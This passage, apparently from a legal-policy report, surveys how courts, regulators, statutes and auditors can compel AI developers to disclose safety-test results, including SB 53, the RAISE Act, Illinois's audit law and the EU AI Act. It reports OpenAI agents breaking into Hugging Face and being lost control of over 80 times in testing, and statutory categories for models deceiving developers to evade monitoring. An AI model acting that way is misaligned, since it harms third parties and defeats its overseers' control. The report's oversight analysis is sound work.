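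The Court of Appeal explained in *Black v Sumitomo* (2001) that "likely" here means only that something may well happen. The judge still has discretion, and the court overturned the order in that case because the allegations were speculative and the request was very broad. The applicant normally pays the company's costs, and needs permission to use the documents for another purpose unless a court has read them at a public hearing.

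An English family could meet this test for records about Model A, including a comparison with Model B. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that the United Kingdom is keeping its Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is doubtful whether that Act covers software supplied online. The family would therefore probably have to sue for negligence. The company's knowledge would then be a central issue, which would strengthen the family's case for disclosure of the comparison. The subscriber would fail the test because they have no prospective claim.

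The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation closes on January 14, 2027, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

English courts can also order someone who isn't the wrongdoer to disclose information. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), a drug company knew that importers were infringing its patent but didn't know who they were, and the House of Lords ordered the customs authorities to name them. The applicant must show that someone has at least arguably done wrong, that the applicant needs the information to act against that person, and that the respondent was mixed up in the wrongdoing and wasn't just a witness. The order must also be proportionate. A woman harassed by a stranger with fake psychological reports could use this rule to get the sender's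 name from a chatbot company. The rule would do little for someone who wants Model B's tests, because an outside evaluator who ran them is at most a witness and the family already knows which company it blames.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that this right entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result.

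A company would not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula, but it might by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. A chatbot's reply usually isn't such a decision, though an automatic ban from the service might be. Simulated conversations about self-harm contain no data about the subscriber, so the GDPR gives the subscriber no right to see them. The subscriber could ask whether the company trained Model B on their conversations, but the answer wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

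The GDPR's ordinary right of access is more useful to the injured user, who can ask for a copy of their conversations and any personal details the chatbot remembered. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records to sue the dentist was entitled to a free first copy without giving a reason. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes unrelated to data protection, which could make it harder to collect evidence this way.

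### If the family lived in Germany

If the family from the invented case lived in Germany, the user's conversations would probably make the family's claim plausible. But Model A went on the market before December 9, 2026, so the family couldn't use the new disclosure right and would have to rely on the older, narrow rules. The first people who can use the new right against this company will probably be those whom Model B injures. They could ask for the self-harm tests that the company ran before launching Model B.

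The German family's best chance of getting the documents might be a court in California. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a federal judge can order a company in the judge's district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the lawsuit need not have begun, as long as the applicant reasonably contemplates it. The judge can refuse if the request is too burdensome or looks like an attempt to get around the foreign country's rules. The company would argue that the family is trying to get around German law, which deliberately limits the new right to newer products. The family could answer that the old German rules don't provide the documents but don't forbid it to get them elsewhere.

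The German family could also wait for the US cases to produce documents it can use. Legal 500 reports that claimants abroad increasingly use documents from US lawsuits, including confidential ones that became public at trial. But a protective order would probably keep Model B's tests from the family too until a US court unseals them.

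## What developers must publish and what regulators can demand

The court procedures described so far mostly serve people who have already been hurt. Lawmakers can instead require developers to publish certain facts or send them to an official, even if no one has been injured or has asked for them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done this. If Model B's developer earns more than $500 million a year and also sells in Europe, it will be subject to all four sets of rules.

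### Three state laws from one template

California acted first with SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) replaces the original with one close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share one core template.

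The thresholds are identical. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model meant to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by building on an older model. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

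Each law requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Model B is new, so it needs a report, but the company can publish it at launch. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Staff have therefore been using Model B without triggering the duty.

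None of the laws defines "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, so in practice it sets the standard itself. This matters for updates like the October 2025 version of GPT-5, whose mental health scores were very different from those of the August version.

Every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

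The definition of catastrophic risk is the problem for the family, the subscriber and the charity. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that deepens suicidal thoughts harms people one at a time, so the company could leave every self-harm test out of Model B's report and still comply with all three laws.

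Another California law, SB 243, comes closer. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue, which few laws in this field allow. But from the published details, the subscriber would learn what the company intends to do, not how Model B performed in tests. The company might also argue that a general-purpose chatbot isn't a companion chatbot.

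### Internal use, incidents and redactions

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but the information goes to officials. A large developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose a different schedule and notify the state, while in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree to it.

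Developers must also report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which doesn't require any injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

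A user's suicide after months of conversation with Model A doesn't obviously fit any of these. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might not fit either, since nobody was physically hurt, unless the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework duty from January 1, 2028 |
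| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
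| First yearly public report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The date for Illinois comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The statute sets no separate, later start date for the transparency report, so that duty should begin in January 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework the report draws on.

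Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions first. An attorney general who doubts a redaction would have to ask for the original.

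A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

### Who can enforce the state laws

In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. New York's attorney general can also sue for them. The New York office and the Illinois agency can themselves fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, a separate filing that mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

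The New York and Illinois laws explicitly create no private right of action. California's law lets employees sue over retaliation but gives outsiders no comparable right. A customer who had lost money could try suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers practices that other laws forbid. So if a developer publishes a thin report, a subscriber can complain to an official, but the official doesn't have to act.

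Unlike the agencies in the other two states, New York's office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would serve safety and transparency. The Act's purpose still centres on catastrophic risk, so a rule about self-harm tests would invite a challenge, but the office could plausibly ask for earlier or fuller reports on the risks the Act covers.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

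Outsiders made the first public accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53 makes such frameworks binding, so a developer that breaks its own can face a penalty.

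OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the company's first to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards at that level, for example against a model deceiving its makers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and that it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the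 advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and nobody has publicly reported any penalty or finding since. Nolan reports a public accusation, and SB 53 has no procedure that would have required anyone to answer it.

In this episode, publication worked about as well as it can without access to the underlying records. Because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card, a small group could compare them. But the group couldn't check the autonomy tests or the experts' reasoning, which the dispute depended on. SB 53's good-faith exception protects statements and doesn't mention failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI's reading of its own framework wouldn't automatically be a defence. But a company can avoid the problem next time by rewriting its framework, if it publishes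 the change and a justification within 30 days.

### The European file and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can hear of a model while it is still in training.

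Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep a technical file. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The file covers the model's design, training methods, data sources and computing power. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluation results and adversarial testing. Providers give the file on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission. The public gets a summary of the training content, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

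A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the Act's safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories write a Model Report, which describes the model, their analysis of its systemic risks, their safeguards, their reasons for going ahead and any reports from external evaluators. They must give it to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. They must publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

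The Code covers more of the family's concerns than the state laws do. Every signatory must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and the Code asks companies to look for other risks, including risks to public health. A signatory that finds or reasonably suspects that its model led to even one death must report it to the AI Office as a serious incident within 10 days. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the deadline is 15 days. European officials could therefore learn of an injury linked to Model A that no US state law requires the company to report. Whether Model B's self-harm tests belong in its Model Report still depends first on which risks the company considers systemic.

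The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical file and any other information it needs to check compliance, but it must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because that information isn't enough or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses to provide the information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

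Neither article requires anyone to have been hurt, but they may not help before launch. The Act mostly regulates providers that place a model on the market, and purely internal use generally doesn't count as doing so. Model B's developer could therefore argue that the Commission must wait six weeks. That would be risky for a company that wants a good relationship with the regulator on release day, and the Commission could still ask about Model A, including how it compares with its successor.

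### Investigations that don't wait for an injury

US officials have had broader powers than these for decades, under laws that don't mention AI. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being violated, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". The agency doesn't need a plaintiff, an injury or a pending case. Its demand must be within its authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information.

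Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions under oath for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked, among other things, how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects on children and teenagers before and after release. The subscriber and the charity are asking nearly the same question about Model B.

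FTC 6(b) studies can be slow. The agency sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot developer might release a dozen newer models in that time. The FTC can open an investigation sooner if a company's answers are alarming, but outsiders have to wait for the report.

State attorneys general can send subpoenas or civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce documents or answer questions before any lawsuit. Texas sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 while investigating whether they misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's Supreme Court upheld similar powers for heads of state departments on much the same terms as *Morton Salt*.

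California has since used them on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His statement covered cyberattacks by models in testing and development as well as by released models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

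Bonta sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental versions of OpenAI's models carried out the attack and that the company deliberately removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with them. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint discloses that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Still, a regulator obtained and published information about unreleased models that no transparency report had to include.

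California and OpenAI disagree about how well the company answered the state's questions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta is right, a subpoena is useful only when officials are willing to go to court over a poor answer.

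The suit's cover page cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) stresses that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. Those broad, older laws cover conduct toward the public generally, even if it doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

A company can ask a court to narrow or cancel an official demand for information if it is too broad or burdensome, and courts can block a demand that punishes speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring Texas from enforcing its demand against Media Matters, which had published critical research about X, because the demand looked like retaliation.

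### What stays out of public view

The public sees the framework, the redacted transparency report and, eventually, a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. It doesn't see the full risk assessments, test transcripts, internal-use summaries or individual incident reports.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so a charity can't obtain them with a public-records request. The California Legislature argued that disclosing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Illinois exempts the same material, along with unredacted audit reports.

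New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover them, but a judge would probably read it as lawmakers intended, and New York's general protection for trade secrets would still apply.

It is just as hard for outsiders to get the answers companies give investigators. The FTC may not publish companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial information. California makes it an offence for officials to divulge confidential business information they obtained by subpoena, except in limited settings such as court testimony. In the EU, people can request documents from the Commission, but it can refuse requests in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public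 interest in disclosure.

This secrecy has some justification, because a company will write a franker assessment if its rivals and critics won't read it, and a description of how a model evades monitoring could help someone misuse it. The case for secrecy is weaker for a table of self-harm scores, which wouldn't help an attacker.

### Does forced publication violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and companies can invoke it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, courts are lenient about requirements to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service. They are much stricter when the state makes a company express an opinion.

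In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state called this transparency about a product. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In a settlement the next year, California agreed not to enforce it.

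*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which the same court decided a few weeks earlier, is arguably a greater threat to AI laws. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court held that this requirement, too, probably violated the First Amendment, even though companies would have given the reports only to the state. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it write about the dangers of its own product.

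California has some good answers to the objections that SB 53 compels speech and exposes secrets. The law lets each developer write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, then requires it to summarise assessments made under that framework. The risks covered are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are further from political opinion than disinformation is. The redaction clause protects many secrets, and a subpoena for existing test results doesn't require anyone to write an opinion.

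Those answers would be weaker for a law that required developers to publish self-harm tests, because grading a chatbot's conversations means judging the content of what it says. A state could require only numbers, such as the share of simulated conversations in which the model offered a crisis line, and argue that these are as factual as a crash-test score. But numbers alone leave out much of what makes the tests informative, as Anthropic's experts found when they read the transcripts for Fable 5.1.

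In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes the complaint, in which xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and destroys its trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public".

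The usual reply is that the law requires a high-level summary, not the data itself. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. OpenAI's European summary for Astra suggests that a company can describe trillions of words of data without giving a competitor much to copy. Critics of disclosure laws could fairly ask what the public gains from a summary that vague.

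### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can displace state AI laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year supporters tried to put an override in the annual defence bill, but that failed too. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had opposed the override, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile opened an inquiry into overriding state laws.

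In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal state laws. The administration has otherwise preferred voluntary commitments, such as the statement of principles that the leaders of six companies signed with the president in September 2026, which gives outsiders no rights.

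The states have continued to legislate. *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to. All three state laws let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

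If Congress overrode these laws, the frameworks and transparency reports could become voluntary again. State investigations would be harder to block, because they rest on consumer protection laws that apply to every business. Congress would need an unusually broad ban to stop an attorney general from investigating whether a chatbot company had deceived its customers.

### The attorney general and the charity

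The attorney general who has received complaints about Model A is the only one of the five parties with a strong chance of seeing Model B's self-harm tests before release. AI statutes aren't much help because they deal with catastrophic risk. The best tool is a subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. The complaints are a reason to investigate, and if the company advertises its chatbot as safe for vulnerable people, its tests are relevant to whether that claim is true. The attorney general could ask for the comparison of the two models, the results for each snapshot of B and the draft risk assessment.

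Six weeks is tight, since Bonta took about that long to get from a subpoena to a lawsuit in an investigation already under way, and a company can use up much of that time by objecting. A narrow request with a short deadline would be harder to resist than one for every safety record. The company also has a reason to cooperate, since it would not want to launch while publicly accused of hiding self-harm results.

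If the tests are bad, the attorney general can negotiate a delay or a fix, or ask a judge for an injunction. Florida's attorney general has asked for a much broader temporary order, barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge would find it easier to order a single safeguard for a particular chatbot.

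The charity has no power to demand any of this. It can read the company's framework now and compare it with the system card on release day, as the Midas Project did. It can also complain to the attorney general, send evidence to the EU's scientific panel, or file an incident report with the state, which the state may review but doesn't have to. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain risk staff who take concerns about Model B to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but they don't protect an employee who leaks information to a campaign group like the charity.

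The charity's most useful step before release is probably to persuade the attorney general to ask the right questions. It could explain, for example, why the transcripts matter as well as the scores, and why the tests should include the website's standing instructions. The charity won't see the answers unless the attorney general sues or reaches a settlement that makes them public.

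## Laws and agreements that give auditors access

Unlike the charity, an auditor can go inside the company and read its files. No US law yet requires companies to let auditors in, but Illinois will from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also agreed to use outside evaluators for some models. For each arrangement, an outsider would want to know who picks and pays the auditor, what the company must show and when, who reads the report, and what happens if the report is unfavorable.

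### The yearly audit in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Developers don't have to give access to anyone except the auditor they hire, and nobody else can ask for an audit or take part in one. In July 2026, it was the only AI law in the country that required such audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois passed the requirement despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

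The developer picks and pays the auditor, but under the text the Illinois General Assembly enacted, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier model safety. Its report must list the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest". It also doesn't stop a firm that helped write the developer's safety framework from auditing it, or limit how many years in a row one firm can do the audits.

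The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid copying or note-taking, and require confidentiality. The Act doesn't mention running the model. An auditor could argue that its own tests are reasonably necessary, but its job is to check whether the company has met its duties, and documents will usually be enough for that.

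The audit covers the duties in the same section of the Act, which are to follow the framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries about internal use, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit covers it only as far as the framework does. Because all of this concerns catastrophic risk, a company could pass its audit without showing anyone its self-harm tests.

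Audits take place on a fixed schedule, regardless of when models are released. An audit can still cover an unreleased model, because the framework must explain how the company decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the auditor can check whether staff followed those steps. But developers release new models every few months, so most will launch between audits. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, but the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

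Only the company is sure to get the full report. It must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who may also ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". So the Act doesn't entitle officials to see more than the public does. But unredacted reports are exempt from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to hold some. Officials could get one by subpoena or from a company that volunteered it.

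An auditor that finds the company failed to meet its duties must describe the failure and may recommend improvements, which the company doesn't have to adopt. The attorney general can sue a company that broke its own framework, and a signed report documenting the violation would be strong evidence. The penalty is unlikely to worry a covered company, since the maximum for a first violation is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

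### New York dropped its audit

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act disagree about whether it requires audits, probably because they rely on different versions. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the Act's obligations, while the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped them. The Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul wrote at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

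The amended text published by the New York State Senate does not require audits. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a company that used none would apparently only have to say so. The state office's power to ask for more reporting probably wouldn't let it order an audit, and a company could fairly object that lawmakers had just removed the audit requirement.

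### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, assign an internal team to check those controls, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

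The accord covers models during training as well as after release, so as written it applies to a successor model earlier than the Illinois audit is likely to. But the auditor assesses the company's controls, and a company could have good controls and still release a model that responds badly to suicidal users. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems, but not harm to a chatbot's own users. It also doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings.

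Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and doesn't set out what auditors must test or who they should be. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check.

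In its statement, the White House described the auditor's job as helping "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That sounds broader than the accord, but a company could reasonably follow the accord's text, since that is what it signed.

The accord might still have some legal effect. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking a public promise. That would fit the agency's power over deceptive business practices, but the agency would have to choose to act. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December dates.

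### Europe's exemption for similar models

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The company chooses the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information and time. It then attaches any reports they produce to the Model Report it gives the AI Office.

The Code has two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

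The second exception, which applies to many successor models, lets a company skip outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model will usually be an older one that passed the company's full risk assessment, and the company must have no good reason to doubt that result. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

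The exception is a sensible way to save effort on small updates. A flagship successor is normally more capable than the model it replaces, so it should fail the comparison on risks such as cyberattacks. The exception is more useful for cheaper versions of an existing model, and for risks on which the quick tests show no change. But the company makes the comparison itself, and quick tests can miss a lot, just as average scores hid differences between models in the research on sycophancy.

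The exception could also cause trouble for a company being sued. The company avoids outside testing in Europe by showing that Model B resembles Model A, which is also how the family gains access to B's records in a US court. If the company has told the AI Office that the two models are alike on some risk related to the family's claim, it will find it hard to argue to a California judge that they are too different to compare.

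After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. This is the only arrangement here that lets an outsider such as the charity apply to become an evaluator, though the charity would need the expertise to qualify. The exception for similar models also applies.

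European officials can do more about a bad result than anyone in the US. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Those powers apply to models already on the market, so they would probably come too late to stop a launch.

### Government testing before release

Governments also test new models, without payment from the developer. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's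 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government wants to look for national security risks, and developers can decline, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

A government can influence a release without the power to block it, as the government's request over GPT-5.6 showed. Outsiders see little of what leads to such a request. In a September 9 letter to the president, a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework behind the June order and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A company that shares its model under the framework therefore knows more about the rules than the public does.

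Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. It has published more than its American counterpart lately, but usually too late for anyone to act before a launch. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release, and on OpenAI's o1, about two weeks after its release. In both reports, the institutes cautioned that they had had limited time for testing. They concentrate on matters such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the strength of safeguards, so neither is likely to provide information about how Model B talks to a user in crisis.

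### Auditing without agreed standards

Developers who oppose compulsory audits argue that auditors would have to rely on subjective judgement, because nobody has agreed on what to check or what counts as a pass. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and an unfavourable conclusion could expose it to a penalty. Hochul made a similar complaint about the original New York law.

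When Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, it wrote that there were no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar point when defending its own programme, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

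The Illinois law avoids some of the difficulty by having auditors check whether the company did what it said it would do. An auditor can determine fairly objectively whether staff ran a promised test before a launch and whether the right person approved the result. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, however, an auditor could have seen the tests that the Midas Project couldn't, but would still have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant by long-range autonomy. A company can also pass easily if its framework promises very little.

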